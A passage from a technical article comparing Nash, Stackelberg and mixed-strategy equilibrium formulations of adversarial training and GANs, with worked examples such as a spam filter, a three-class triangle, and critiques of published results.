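| $\sin(x+y)$ | No | Both players can choose any number; limiting both to values between 0 and 1 creates an equilibrium |
| Gaussian data, generator too narrow | No | The best discriminator favours distant points, and the generator can shift its output freely |
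| Gaussian data, generator too wide (Wasserstein GANs) | Yes | The best discriminator favours central points, and the generator is already as narrow as allowed |
| GAN whose generator can reproduce the data | Yes | A constant discriminator is available |
| Classifier against an attacker who pays | No | Wasted moves cost something; if they are free, an equilibrium can exist |
| Linear spam filter against senders | Yes | Each player's cost is a bowl in its own choice; matching curvature and enough regularisation make the equilibrium unique |

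## The case for a leader-follower formulation

Some games without a pure equilibrium still have an obvious best choice for one of the players. In the Gaussian GAN whose generator is too narrow, the best generator is centred and as wide as its constraint allows, even though it would move away if the discriminator were held fixed. Researchers who favour leader-follower formulations think Nash equilibrium is the wrong thing to look for in such games.

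Jin and colleagues base their argument on the order of play. Game theorists developed Nash equilibrium for games in which both players choose at once, so its definition doesn't specify who moves first. Adversarial training does have a first mover, because a company fixes a classifier's weights and releases it before attackers look for inputs that fool it. To find out how well a set of weights will hold up, the company needs to know the loss after the attacker has responded, which is the inner maximum of the training objective. Swapping min and max would reverse the order of play, and without a convex-concave objective this generally changes the result.

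In a GAN, the order of play comes from the engineers' goal, because generators aren't released for discriminators to attack. Engineers want a generator whose images even the best discriminator cannot tell from real ones, so they judge each generator by the discriminator that does best against it. A generator that does well against only one fixed discriminator can be useless. Farnia and Ozdaglar found that the images deteriorated badly when they froze the discriminator.

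Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give another reason. Many adversarial training setups are not zero-sum in practice, because engineers add regularisers and other helpful terms to only one network's loss. A leader-follower game can describe these setups because each player keeps its own cost, whereas a single min-max formula can't.

### A filter that anticipates the spammer

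Spam filtering was an early application of the leader-follower formulation. In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer proposed Stackelberg prediction games, in which the learner commits to a filter and the sender writes new messages in response. A small general-sum example shows what the learner gains from leading.

Suppose spam has a single feature $x$, the amount of sales language, which is 1 before the sender changes anything. The filter gives each message the score $wx$ and is more likely to block messages with higher scores. The sender wants a low score but also wants to keep the message close to the original, and so minimises $wx + (x-1)^2/2$. The filter is trained to give spam a high score, with a penalty on large weights, so training minimises $-wx + w^2/2$.

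If both choose at once, the sender's best response is $x = 1-w$ and the filter's is $w = x$. They meet at $w = x = 1/2$, where the filter's cost is −1/8 and the sender's is 3/8. If the filter leads, it can put the sender's response into its own cost, which becomes

$$-w(1-w) + \frac{w^2}{2} = \frac{3w^2}{2} - w .$$

The minimum is at $w = 1/3$, and the sender replies with $x = 2/3$. The filter's cost falls to −1/6 and the sender's to 5/18. The filter relies less on a feature that the sender can change, so the sender changes it less, and both are better off than in the Nash equilibrium.

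### Why a solution exists

The main mathematical advantage of the formulation is that a solution exists under weak conditions. Jin and colleagues need only a continuous objective $f(x,y)$ and compact sets of choices for both players. The proof has three steps:

1. For every leader choice $x$, the follower has a best reply, because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. Write $\phi(x) = \max_y f(x,y)$ for the value of that reply.
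2. The function $\phi$ is continuous. On compact sets, a small enough change in $x$ changes $f(x,y)$ by less than any chosen amount for all $y$ at once. If none of the values changes by more than that amount, the largest of them can't either.
3. A continuous function on a compact set also has a minimum, so some $x$ minimises $\phi$. This choice and the follower's best reply form a Stackelberg equilibrium.

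The proof doesn't use convexity, so it isn't affected by the symmetries between hidden units that make Sion's theorem inapplicable. The follower's reply doesn't have to vary smoothly either. In the pursuit game, $\phi(x)$ is the larger of $x^2$ and $(1-x)^2$. The evader's best reply jumps from one end to the other as the pursuer passes the middle, but $\phi$ remains continuous there, with a kink at its minimum.

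Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, apply this reasoning to the networks that engineers train in practice. They object that earlier proofs that Nash equilibria exist let the classifier range over probability distributions or very general classes of functions, whereas in practice the architecture is fixed. In their game, the leader chooses the weights of a network of given width and depth, with every weight between $-E$ and $E$. The follower chooses a rule that changes each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The set of all such rules is not compact, so the proof above does not apply directly. But the attacker can pick the worst change for each input separately, and the permitted changes to one input form a compact set. Gao and colleagues prove that the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium and that the leader's weights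 in it solve the usual adversarial training problem. A most robust network of the chosen architecture therefore exists, if robustness means low average loss under attack, though the theorem does not guarantee that training will find it.

Gao and colleagues also make a stronger claim about adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under every permitted change. They claim that with the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, the equilibrium network has the highest adversarial accuracy of any network with the same architecture. This loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so it is negative when the classifier is correct.

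The proof in the July 2022 version appears to have a gap, because it treats the network with the lowest average margin loss as if it also makes the fewest errors. A linear classifier gives a counterexample. Let 60% of the data be positive examples at $x=1$ and 40% negative examples at $x=0$, and let the attacker move each point by up to 0.1. The classifier labels a point positive if $ax+b>0$, where $a$ and $b$ must lie between −1 and 1. Its margin loss is $-(ax+b)$ on positive examples and $ax+b$ on negative ones.

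| Weights | Worst-case loss, positive examples | Worst-case loss, negative examples | Average loss | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=1$ | −1.9 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 60% |
| $a=1,\ b=-0.5$ | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 100% |

The first classifier has the lowest average loss possible within the limits on the weights, but it labels everything positive. Its very confident predictions on the positive examples offset its errors on the negative ones. The existence result does not depend on this step, so it still holds.

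Gao and colleagues also trained two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, against attacks with the margin loss. They then retrained the networks on unaltered images while limiting how far the weights could move. When the weights could change by up to 3%, the larger network's accuracy on unaltered images rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, while its adversarial accuracy stayed at about 40%. Many networks with similar weights were about equally robust, so an engineer could choose among them by their accuracy on unaltered images. The experiment doesn't show whether 40% is the most that this architecture can reach.

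### Solutions that hold up to small changes

Training algorithms for deep networks search locally, so it helps to have a local version of the Stackelberg equilibrium. Jin and colleagues call theirs a local minimax point. A pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is one if there is a function $h$, with $h(\delta)$ shrinking to zero as $\delta$ does, such that for every small enough $\delta$,

$$f(x^*, y) \;\le\; f(x^*, y^*) \;\le\; \max_{\|y' - y^*\| \le h(\delta)} f(x, y')$$

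for all $x$ within $\delta$ of $x^*$ and all $y$ within $\delta$ of $y^*$. The first inequality means that the follower can't gain by a small change. The second means that if the leader makes a small change, the follower has a small reply that leaves the leader no better off. A local Nash equilibrium is stricter, because there the leader's change must fail to pay even if the follower stays put.

Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, show that the definition is equivalent to a simpler one. The follower's choice $y^*$ must be a local maximum of $f(x^*, y)$, and for every small enough $\varepsilon$ the leader's choice $x^*$ must be a local minimum of

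$$\phi_\varepsilon(x) = \max_{\|y - y^*\| \le \varepsilon} f(x,y),$$

the result when the follower may move by at most $\varepsilon$.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference from a Nash equilibrium with

$$f(x,y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2 .$$

At the origin both slopes are zero. If the follower stays at $y=0$, the objective is $-x^2$, and the leader, who is minimising, gains by moving in either direction. The origin is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, not even a local one. But the follower would not stay there. For a given $x$ its best reply is $y = 5x/2$, and putting this into the objective gives

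$$-x^2 + \frac{25x^2}{2} - \frac{25x^2}{4} = 5.25\,x^2 .$$

This function has its lowest point at zero, so the origin is both a local and a global minimax point. For example, if the leader moves to 0.1, the objective falls to −0.01 while the follower stays at zero, then rises to 0.0525 once the follower responds.

The follower must be able to move far enough to counter the leader's move. If the follower can move by at most $\varepsilon$, it can make any leader move of up to about $4.8\varepsilon$ unprofitable, but the leader would gain from a larger move. This is why the definition lets the two players' neighbourhoods differ in size. Zhang and colleagues show that if the leader's neighbourhood does not have to shrink along with the follower's, the definition again gives a local Nash equilibrium when the objective is continuous.

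The interaction between the players must also be strong enough. If we replace the 5 with $c$, the leader minimizes $(c^2/4 - 1)x^2$, which curves upward only when $|c| > 2$. With $c=1$, the leader gains by moving away from the origin even after the follower's best reply.

The conditions for a local minimax point generalise this calculation. The first-order condition is that both slopes are zero, as for a local Nash equilibrium when neither player is at the edge of its permitted range. For the second-order condition, take one parameter per player and write $f_{xx}$, $f_{yy}$ and $f_{xy}$ for the second derivatives. Suppose the follower is at a proper peak, with $f_{yy} < 0$. When the leader moves by a small amount, the follower's best reply moves by $-f_{xy}/f_{yy}$ times that amount, so the curvature that the leader faces is

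$$f_{xx} - \frac{f_{xy}^2}{f_{yy}} .$$

At a local minimax point this quantity cannot be negative, and if it is positive the point is certainly a local minimax point. In the example it is $-2 + 25/2 = 10.5$. Since $f_{yy}$ is negative, the second term can only help, which is why every strict local Nash equilibrium passes the test too. With many parameters the expression becomes the matrix

$$\nabla^2_{xx} f - \nabla^2_{xy} f\,\big(\nabla^2_{yy} f\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{yx} f ,$$

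which must not curve downwards in any direction.

Fiez and colleagues independently proposed a similar definition for general-sum games, the differential Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader minimises its cost $f_1(x,y)$ and the follower minimises its cost $f_2(x,y)$. Near the equilibrium, solving $\partial f_2/\partial y = 0$ for $y$ gives the follower's reply $r(x)$. The pair $(x, r(x))$ is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if $f_1(x, r(x))$, as a function of $x$ alone, has zero slope and curves strictly upwards there. In the spam example, $r(w) = 1-w$ and the filter's cost has slope $3w-1$ and curvature 3, so $w=1/3$ qualifies. In a zero-sum game, the definition gives the same points as the strict version of the second-order test above.

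The spam example also shows that in a general-sum game, the leader can have a reason to break its best commitment. At $w=1/3$, if the sender's message stayed fixed at $x=2/3$, the filter's cost would have slope $w - x = -1/3$, so the filter could lower its cost by raising its weight. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, each player's cost has zero slope in that player's own action at a local minimax point away from the edges.

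### A scale between Nash and Stackelberg

A Nash equilibrium tests the leader's choice against a follower who can't reply at all, and a global Stackelberg equilibrium tests it against one who can reply without restriction. The proximal equilibrium of Farnia and Ozdaglar covers the cases in between. It lets the discriminator reply but charges it for moving. For a GAN objective $V(G,D)$ and a charge $\lambda$, they define

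$$V_\lambda^{\text{prox}}(G,D) = \max_{\tilde D}\; V(G,\tilde D) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\tilde D - D\|^2 ,$$

and a pair is a $\lambda$-proximal equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of this new objective. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, any reply becomes too expensive and only Nash equilibria remain. At $\lambda = 0$ replies are free, and the condition picks out the global Stackelberg equilibria. In between, raising $\lambda$ can only remove equilibria, never add any, so the largest $\lambda$ at which a pair survives is a measure of how much it depends on the follower's reply. In the game $-x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, with the follower in the discriminator's place, the origin survives up to $\lambda = 10.5$.

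The narrow Gaussian generator of the previous section is also a proximal equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove this for the second-order Wasserstein GAN whenever the best discriminators against the various generators form a convex set. They measure the distance between two discriminators by how much their slopes differ, averaged over the data. In the one-dimensional example, shifting the generator's output by 3 lowered the objective from 1/2 to −4 against a frozen discriminator. With $\lambda = 1$, the discriminator can switch to the best response to the shifted generator. This raises the objective to 5, and subtracting the distance penalty of 4.5 leaves the original 1/2, so the generator gains nothing by shifting. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove a similar theorem for the ordinary Wasserstein GAN under stricter conditions.

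They then repeated their freezing experiment with this change. They kept the trained discriminator as the reference point and continued training the generator, but let the discriminator take 50 optimisation steps in reply to each generator update, with $\lambda = 0.1$. For the GAN with spectral normalisation, whose images had become unrecognisable in the first experiment, the objective now barely changed and the images kept their quality. They report similar results for the two Wasserstein GANs. This supports the leader-follower reading of trained GANs, since the generator that was unstable against a fixed discriminator became stable once the discriminator could respond. The test follows only one path of generator updates, so it doesn't prove that the pairs are equilibria.

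Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained GANs on the proximal objective from the start. On CIFAR-10, this raised the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, by 0.4 to 1.7 points in all four setups they tried. Some of the gain could come from extra discriminator training, because the discriminator took 20 steps for each generator step in proximal training and only 5 in their ordinary runs.

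### When one player's choice restricts the other's

In the zero-sum games so far, the order of play has mattered only when the objective is not convex-concave or the players' choices are limited to a few discrete options. Goktas and Greenwald (2021), in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, show that it can matter even for a convex-concave objective if the players share a constraint. Let $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, and let the players' choices satisfy $x + y \le 0$. One player minimises and the other maximises

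$$x^2 + y + 1 .$$

If the minimiser leads, the maximiser replies with the largest allowed $y$, which is $-x$. The leader then faces $x^2 - x + 1$, which has its minimum of 3/4 at $x = 1/2$. If the maximiser leads, it can choose $y = 1$. The constraint then forces the minimiser to play $x = -1$, and the value is 3.

Here each player does better by going first. This can't happen in an ordinary zero-sum game, because the second player can ignore the first one's move. With a shared constraint, the first player's move can rule out some of the second player's choices. Min max is then smaller than max min, so the duality gap is negative.

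The leader may also have no best choice, even when the objective and the constraint are both continuous. Suppose the leader picks $x$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $x+y$, the follower picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to maximise it, and the two must satisfy $xy \le 0$. If the leader chooses 0, the follower chooses 1, and the result is 1. If the leader chooses any positive number, the follower must choose 0, and the result is $x$. The leader can bring the result as close to 0 as it likes but can't make it 0, so it has no best choice. The second step of the existence proof fails because the follower's options shrink suddenly when $x$ becomes positive. Goktas and Greenwald rule out such jumps by requiring, among other things, that the functions defining the constraints be quasi-concave in both choices together.

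This is a strong argument for stating the order of play in markets, their main application, because prices determine what buyers can afford. It is weaker for the standard training objectives, because the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ does not depend on the classifier's weights and a GAN's generator does not limit which discriminators are available.

### What existence leaves open

A Stackelberg equilibrium can exist and still give the leader no guidance. In the game $\sin(x+y)$, the maximising follower can reach 1 whatever the minimising leader commits to, so every leader choice is optimal. The local definition doesn't help either. Every pair at which the sine is 1 is a local minimax point, because the follower can undo any small move by the leader.

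A defender of the formulation can answer that this is true of the game. If the follower sees the leader's number before replying, all numbers are equally bad for the leader, and a theory that ranked one above the others would be wrong. The leader needs a richer set of commitments, such as the mixed strategies that bring the expected value down to 0. Gao and colleagues call for practical ways to use mixed strategies in deep learning.

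Computation is a more serious difficulty. Zhang and colleagues point out that finding the follower's global maximum is NP-hard when the objective is not concave in $y$, so no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently. The leader's problem is no easier, since $\phi$ is usually not convex and can have kinks even when $f$ is smooth. Settling for a local maximum on the follower's side means that the leader optimises against a reply that is not the follower's best.

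A game from Jin and colleagues shows how far wrong this can go:

$$f(x,y) = 0.2\,xy - \cos y .$$

Suppose the leader chooses any real number $x$ to minimise a payoff, and the follower chooses $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$ to maximise it. At $x=0$ the follower's best replies are $\pi$ and $-\pi$, which both give a payoff of 1. If $x$ is positive, the follower does better near $\pi$, and if $x$ is negative, the follower does better near $-\pi$. Either way the payoff rises above 1, so $x=0$ is the leader's best choice.

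Suppose the follower starts at $\pi$ and only searches nearby. The leader can then lower the objective by moving left. At $x=-1$ the follower's best reply near $\pi$ gives about 0.39, a large apparent improvement for the leader. But a follower that searched the whole range would find a reply near $-\pi$ that gives about 1.65, so the move has made the leader's true worst case worse.

This game has a global Stackelberg equilibrium but no local minimax point. The slope in $x$ is $0.2y$, which is zero only at $y=0$, and the slope in $y$ is then zero only at $x=0$. That point is a local minimum in $y$, but the follower is maximising. The global solution isn't even a point where both slopes are zero, whereas in ordinary minimisation a global minimum is always a local one. Jin and colleagues show that local minimax points can fail to exist even when both players choose from compact sets.

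Supporters of the formulation reply that finding a Nash equilibrium is also NP-hard in general for these objectives, and that local Nash equilibria fail to exist more often than local minimax points. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, so moving to the weaker notion never loses a solution. Supporters also reply that some followers have tractable problems. Jin and colleagues prove that a global Stackelberg equilibrium is also a local minimax point if, for every leader choice, all the follower's local maxima are global and the objective is strongly concave near them. They also study a leader that uses gradient descent against a follower whose reply always comes within some error of the true maximum. The leader approaches a point where a smoothed version of $\phi$ is nearly flat, up to a term proportional to the follower's error. It is an empirical question whether a deep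 network's opponent comes that close, and the cosine game shows what happens to a leader that wrongly assumes it does.

### Ties and flat directions

When the follower has several best replies, its choice among them can greatly affect the leader's payoff in a general-sum game, but not in a zero-sum game, where they all give the leader the same payoff. Fiez and colleagues define the global Stackelberg equilibrium so that the leader assumes the follower breaks ties in the way that hurts the leader most. Under that rule, an equilibrium may not exist. In the two-by-two game with the moves Up and Down, the leader's payoff approaches 3.5 as its probability of Up rises towards one half, but drops to 1.5 at exactly one half, so the leader has no best commitment. Goktas and Greenwald accordingly note that their existence theorem does not extend to general-sum games.

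The differential Stackelberg equilibrium avoids ties locally by assuming that the follower's cost curves strictly upwards around its reply, so there is only one best reply nearby. Many networks violate this assumption. In the two-unit network of the previous section, doubling $a_1$ and halving $b_1$ leaves the output unchanged, so a follower built this way has a direction in which its cost is flat. A penalty on large weights can remove this particular flatness. Without one, the second-order test for local minimax points doesn't apply either, because it divides by the follower's curvature, which is zero in that direction.

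Later work has extended the theory to such cases. Zhang and colleagues derive conditions that do not require the follower's curvature to be invertible and that allow constraints on both players' choices. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) refines the definition. The original definition lets the follower's neighbourhood $h(\delta)$ shrink much more slowly than the leader's, so a tiny move by the leader might require a far larger reply. A calm local minimax point is one for which $h(\delta)$ is at most a fixed multiple of $\delta$. With this requirement, Ma and colleagues derive tests that also cover objectives with kinks and non-convex choice sets. The requirement is mild, since all strict local minimax points and differential Stackelberg equilibria satisfy it.

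Their motivating example comes from fair classification, where the leader trains a model to have a low loss on whichever group it serves worst. The model has one parameter $x$, and its losses on two groups are $x - x^3$ and $-x^3$. The follower puts weight $y$ on the first group and $1-y$ on the second, with $y$ between 0 and 1, so the objective is

$$f(x,y) = -x^3 + xy .$$

At the origin the follower is indifferent, and the objective has no curvature in $y$ because it is linear in $y$. The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, since the leader would gain by increasing $x$ if $y$ stayed at 0. But a positive $x$ makes the first group the worse-off group, and the follower can respond by shifting weight onto it. If the leader moves by at most $\delta$, with $\delta \le 1$, a shift of $\delta$ is enough to cancel the gain. The origin is therefore a calm local minimax point, although the earlier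 second-order test cannot classify it.

The cosine game has no calm local minimax point either, because a stricter definition can't add solutions. Zhang and colleagues also propose a weaker notion, the local robust point, in which each player guards against small changes by the other and neither has to be the leader. The origin of the cosine game is a local robust point, but the follower gets only −1 there and could get 1 by moving to $\pi$.

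## The case for simultaneous play with randomised strategies

A leader that must commit to one classifier or generator is predictable, so its opponent can look for weaknesses in that network. Researchers who favour randomisation consider this disadvantage avoidable. If a game has no pure equilibrium, they let both players use mixed strategies and look for a mixed equilibrium.

Grnarova and colleagues argue that even engineers who only want a good generator have reason to seek a mixed equilibrium rather than solve the generator's min-max problem directly, because a mixed equilibrium gives the generator player a worst case at least as good as any single generator's. They illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors and prove that it also holds, up to the approximation error, for the approximate equilibria their algorithm finds.

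### Three classes on a triangle

An invented example shows what a classifier can lose by being predictable. Three classes, A, B and C, are equally likely, and each is a single point at one corner of an equilateral triangle with side 1. The attacker can move a point by up to 0.55, so it can move any two classes to the midpoint between them, which is 0.5 from each. It can't move all three to the same place, because every point in the plane is at least 0.577 from at least one corner.

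Suppose a deterministic classifier leads. It must give the midpoint between A and B a single label, so the attacker can cause an error on at least one of the two classes by moving that class's inputs there. The same holds for every pair, so at most one class is safe and the error is at least 2/3. A classifier that always predicts A has an error of exactly 2/3, so no deterministic classifier does better under attack than one that ignores its input.

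If a deterministic attacker leads instead, it sends each class to one place, and the classifier sees where each class went before it assigns labels. The classifier can make errors only where classes share a place. At most two classes can do so, and the classifier labels one of them correctly, so the error is 1/3.

If both the attacker and the classifier can randomise, the error is 1/2 whoever commits first. The attacker can guarantee this error by flipping a coin to send each class to one of its two midpoints. Every midpoint then receives two classes in equal amounts, so any classifier errs half the time. The classifier can hold the error to 1/2 by flipping a coin between two rules. The first rule ranks the classes A, B, C and labels each point with the highest-ranked class that the attacker could have moved there. The second reverses the ranking. The rules disagree wherever two classes can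 meet, so each class gets its correct label at least half the time.

Each of the two rules has a worst-case error of 2/3 on its own. The mixture does better because the attacks that defeat one rule don't always defeat the other. The attacker must move B towards A to fool the first rule about it, and towards C to fool the second.

Randomising helps only when the attacker's budget is between 0.5 and about 0.577. Below 0.5, the attacker can't make the classes meet, and a deterministic classifier makes no errors. From about 0.577, the attacker can send all three classes to the centre, where every classifier, randomised or not, errs two thirds of the time.

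### An equilibrium between mixtures

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that the duality gap closes for far more general data and classifiers, so both orders of play give the same value. In this game, one player picks a distribution over classifiers, for example over a network's weights, and the attacker may move each input at random within its budget. The proof requires the loss to be bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. The 0-1 loss, which counts errors, meets these conditions for networks with continuous activations.

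The proof uses the same linearity as the proof that games with bounded weights have mixed equilibria. The distributions of inputs that the attacker can produce form a convex, compact set, so the attacker always has an optimal strategy. The classifier player may only be able to approach one, so in general the theorem gives an approximate equilibrium, in which the classifier player could improve by at most an arbitrarily small margin. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of weights is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights, or if the classifier player has only finitely many classifiers to mix.

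For an attacker with a fixed budget and no penalty, this settles the question that Pinot and colleagues left open for their own game. It also means that an attacker who doesn't know the classifier player's probabilities can do as much damage as one who tailors the attack to the best mixture. Supporters of randomisation can therefore argue that they don't need to decide who leads, and that in a zero-sum game their real disagreement with the leader-follower camp is about which strategies are available.

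The example that Meunier and colleagues use to motivate the theorem is weaker than the theorem, because it shows only that mixing two classifiers can improve on both of them, not on every deterministic classifier. Half the data are negative and sit at 0, the other half are positive and sit at −1 or 1, and the attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier labels only points to the left of −1/2 positive, and the other only points to the right of 1/2. The attacker can fool either classifier on every input if it is used alone, while choosing between them by a coin flip reduces the error to 3/4. But a classifier that always answers "negative" has an error of only 1/2 on the same data. In the triangle, mixing does improve on every deterministic classifier.

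### Mixtures of generators

In a GAN, a generator player with a mixed strategy draws a network at random for each image, which can widen the range of its output. In the Gaussian game with a generator that is too narrow, the data have variance 4 and a single generator's output has variance at most 1. If the player also draws the shift $u$ from a Gaussian with variance 3, the variances add up to 4 and the output matches the data. This strategy and a discriminator that scores all inputs alike form a mixed equilibrium, although the game has no pure one.

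That mixture contains infinitely many generators. Arora and colleagues prove that a finite number is enough for an approximate equilibrium, in four steps:

1. They begin with an infinite mixture. Assume that for any point, some generator can place its output as close to it as we like. Drawing a real data point at random and using the generator for that point then reproduces the data as closely as we like. Against this mixture, a discriminator whose output can't change too abruptly does no better than answering 1/2 to everything.
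2. They draw $T$ generators from an optimal infinite mixture and give them equal weight. For any one discriminator, the average payoff over these $T$ is probably close to the average over the infinite mixture. The chance that it is worse for the generator by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 T/(2\Delta^2)}$, where $\Delta$ bounds the size of the payoffs.
3. The sample must hold up against all discriminators at once. Discriminators with nearly the same weights get nearly the same payoff, so it is enough to check a fine grid of settings. With $p$ weights, the logarithm of the number of grid points grows roughly like $p \log(p/\varepsilon)$.
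4. They choose $T$ so large that the chances of failure over the whole grid add up to less than 1. Some sample of $T$ generators must then succeed against every discriminator.

The number this requires is

$$T = \frac{C\,\Delta^2\, p \log(Kp/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $K$ combines limits on how fast the networks and the objective can change. Against this mixture, no discriminator can gain more than $\varepsilon$ over answering 1/2.

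The formula doesn't depend on how complicated the data are, but this is limited reassurance because each generator in the first step needs to output only one data point. The finite mixture could therefore be little more than a memorised list. Arora and colleagues also show that a discriminator with $p$ parameters can't tell the full data distribution from a large enough sample of it, and that the required sample size grows with $p$ in the same way as $T$. At an equilibrium of this game, the generator fools the discriminator but may not have learned the data distribution.

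A single network can also represent the mixture of $T$ generators, which turns the mixed equilibrium into an approximate pure one. This larger network takes one extra random number as input. A small subnetwork divides the number's range into $T$ equally likely intervals, one for each generator. It sets a generator's switch to 1 if the number falls in that generator's interval and to 0 otherwise. All $T$ generators process the same noise, but those whose switch is 0 receive a large negative number at their final layer. The ReLU units there turn negative numbers into zero, so only the selected generator produces any output. An additional layer then sums the generators' outputs.

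Because the switches are continuous, they need a short ramp between 0 and 1. On the small fraction of inputs that fall on a ramp, two generators are partly active, which slightly increases the approximation error. A single network can replace the mixture because the objective is linear in the distribution of generated images, so a network that produces the mixed distribution gets the same payoff. The folded generator's size is proportional to $p^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. If $p$ is a million and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $p^2/\varepsilon^2$ is $10^{14}$. The discriminators in the proof still have $p$ parameters. Arora and colleagues leave open whether standard convolutional architectures have a pure equilibrium.

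### Training a mixture

Practical methods must use far fewer networks. MIX+GAN, also from Arora and colleagues, trains as many generators and discriminators as fit in a GPU's memory, usually at most five of each. Each network has a probability of being chosen, and gradient steps adjust these probabilities together with the networks' parameters. The objective is the average payoff over all generator-discriminator pairs, weighted by these probabilities. An extra penalty stops the probabilities from collapsing onto a few networks.

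On CIFAR-10, using five generator-discriminator pairs raised a DCGAN's Inception score from 7.16 to 7.72. A single DCGAN five times as large reached 7.34 after a search over 27 sets of training options, so size alone probably accounts for only about a third of the gain. For a Wasserstein GAN, the score rose from 3.82 to 4.04. These results are decent evidence that small mixtures helped the GANs of 2017, but five generators are far too few for the theorem to explain why.

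Grnarova and colleagues build their mixture over time. In their algorithm, Chekhov GAN, each player responds to all of the opponent's past networks. A player's regret is its total loss over the $T$ rounds minus the total loss of the single choice that would have done best in hindsight. If the players' regrets are $R_1$ and $R_2$, a random draw from each player's past networks gives an approximate equilibrium with error at most

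$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{T}.$$

A player facing the opponent's mixture has the same problem as one looking for the best fixed choice in hindsight. Low regret means that no fixed choice would have helped much.

Their proof covers single-layer discriminators, for which the objective is concave in the discriminator's weights. Regularisation keeps the discriminator from changing much between rounds. A generator that is optimal against the past discriminators is then nearly optimal against the next one, and the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. But the generator player must find the global optimum each round, which no known method guarantees for a deep network.

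A heuristic for deep GANs keeps only a few past networks and takes gradient steps against them. In a test on images made from three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations, an ordinary GAN generated an average of 629 combinations over ten runs. Training against five past networks raised the average to 743, and training against ten raised it to 795. These experiments sampled only from the newest generator, which is a pure strategy. The results therefore support training against past opponents, which may reduce mode collapse, but not the claim that a mixed generator beats a single one.

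Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, note that a GAN on a computer is a finite game, though an enormous one, because computers store weights with finite precision. Von Neumann's theorem therefore applies. Mixing also removes the difference between local and global equilibria, because a player can increase its expected payoff by moving a little probability onto a better strategy anywhere in the strategy space. In the cosine game, for example, a follower at $\pi$ may have a much better reply near $-\pi$ that a nearby search would miss. A follower that can mix can put some probability on that reply without crossing the region in between.

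It still has to find the better reply, and for deep networks this is intractable in general. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore define a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixed strategies that neither player can improve on with one run of the search procedure it has. Their method starts with one generator and one discriminator and repeats the following steps:

1. Train a new generator against the current mixture of discriminators, and a new discriminator against the current mixture of generators.
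2. Stop if the new networks bring no combined gain.
3. Otherwise, add them to a payoff table, and solve the table as a small zero-sum game by linear programming to get the new mixtures.

The researchers tested the method on data from 9 or 16 Gaussian clusters. The mixtures covered every cluster, while ordinary GANs missed some. In one task the mixture used 1,463 parameters in total, compared with 7,653 for the single GAN. The researchers also trained new opponents against each finished pair to see how far it could be exploited. Even large opponents gained almost nothing against the mixture, while small ones could exploit the ordinary GAN. The researchers avoided images because they considered the available quality measures unreliable, so these results don't show that the method scales to realistic data.

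### Randomised classifiers under attack

Pinot and colleagues construct a mixture of two classifiers. They take any deterministic classifier, compute the best attack on it, and train a second classifier on the attacked data. They prove that a suitable mixture has a lower worst-case loss than the first classifier alone. If the attacker incurs a penalty $\lambda$ for each point it moves, the first classifier's weight must exceed both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The second classifier's weight is then below $\lambda$, so fooling it alone gains the attacker less than the penalty. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the required weight goes to 1 and the guarantee disappears, so the theorem doesn't cover the standard attacker, who incurs no penalty.

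Their method, Boosted Adversarial Training, gave the first network a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The table shows the accuracy they reported in 2020 for the mixture and for a single adversarially trained network. The attacks are projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss within the budget, and the Carlini–Wagner attack at the largest budget they tried. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

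| Data and attack | Single network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100, no attack | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 0.26 | 0.40 |

There is a simple reason to doubt the CIFAR-10 figures under attack. Suppose the attacker ignores the second network and uses PGD on the first alone. If the first network is as robust as the single one in the table, which had the same kind of training, its accuracy falls to 0.42. Even if the second network gets every attacked image right, the mixture's accuracy is at most

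$$0.8 \times 0.42 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.536 .$$

That is below the reported 0.55, so the attack on the mixture was probably not the strongest available. The same calculation for the Carlini–Wagner attack gives at most 0.48, compared with the reported 0.53. The mixture may still have some benefit, but the reported figures probably overstate it.

Meunier and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, found a much smaller gain a year later. They trained up to four networks together on CIFAR-10, aiming each attack at the whole mixture and adjusting the mixture's weights during training. Under attack, the mixtures were more accurate than a single adversarially trained network by a little over 1%, and they were no less accurate on unaltered images. The researchers kept the better of two runs for each set-up and warned that the experiments required too much computation to support precise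 conclusions.

### People who game a published rule

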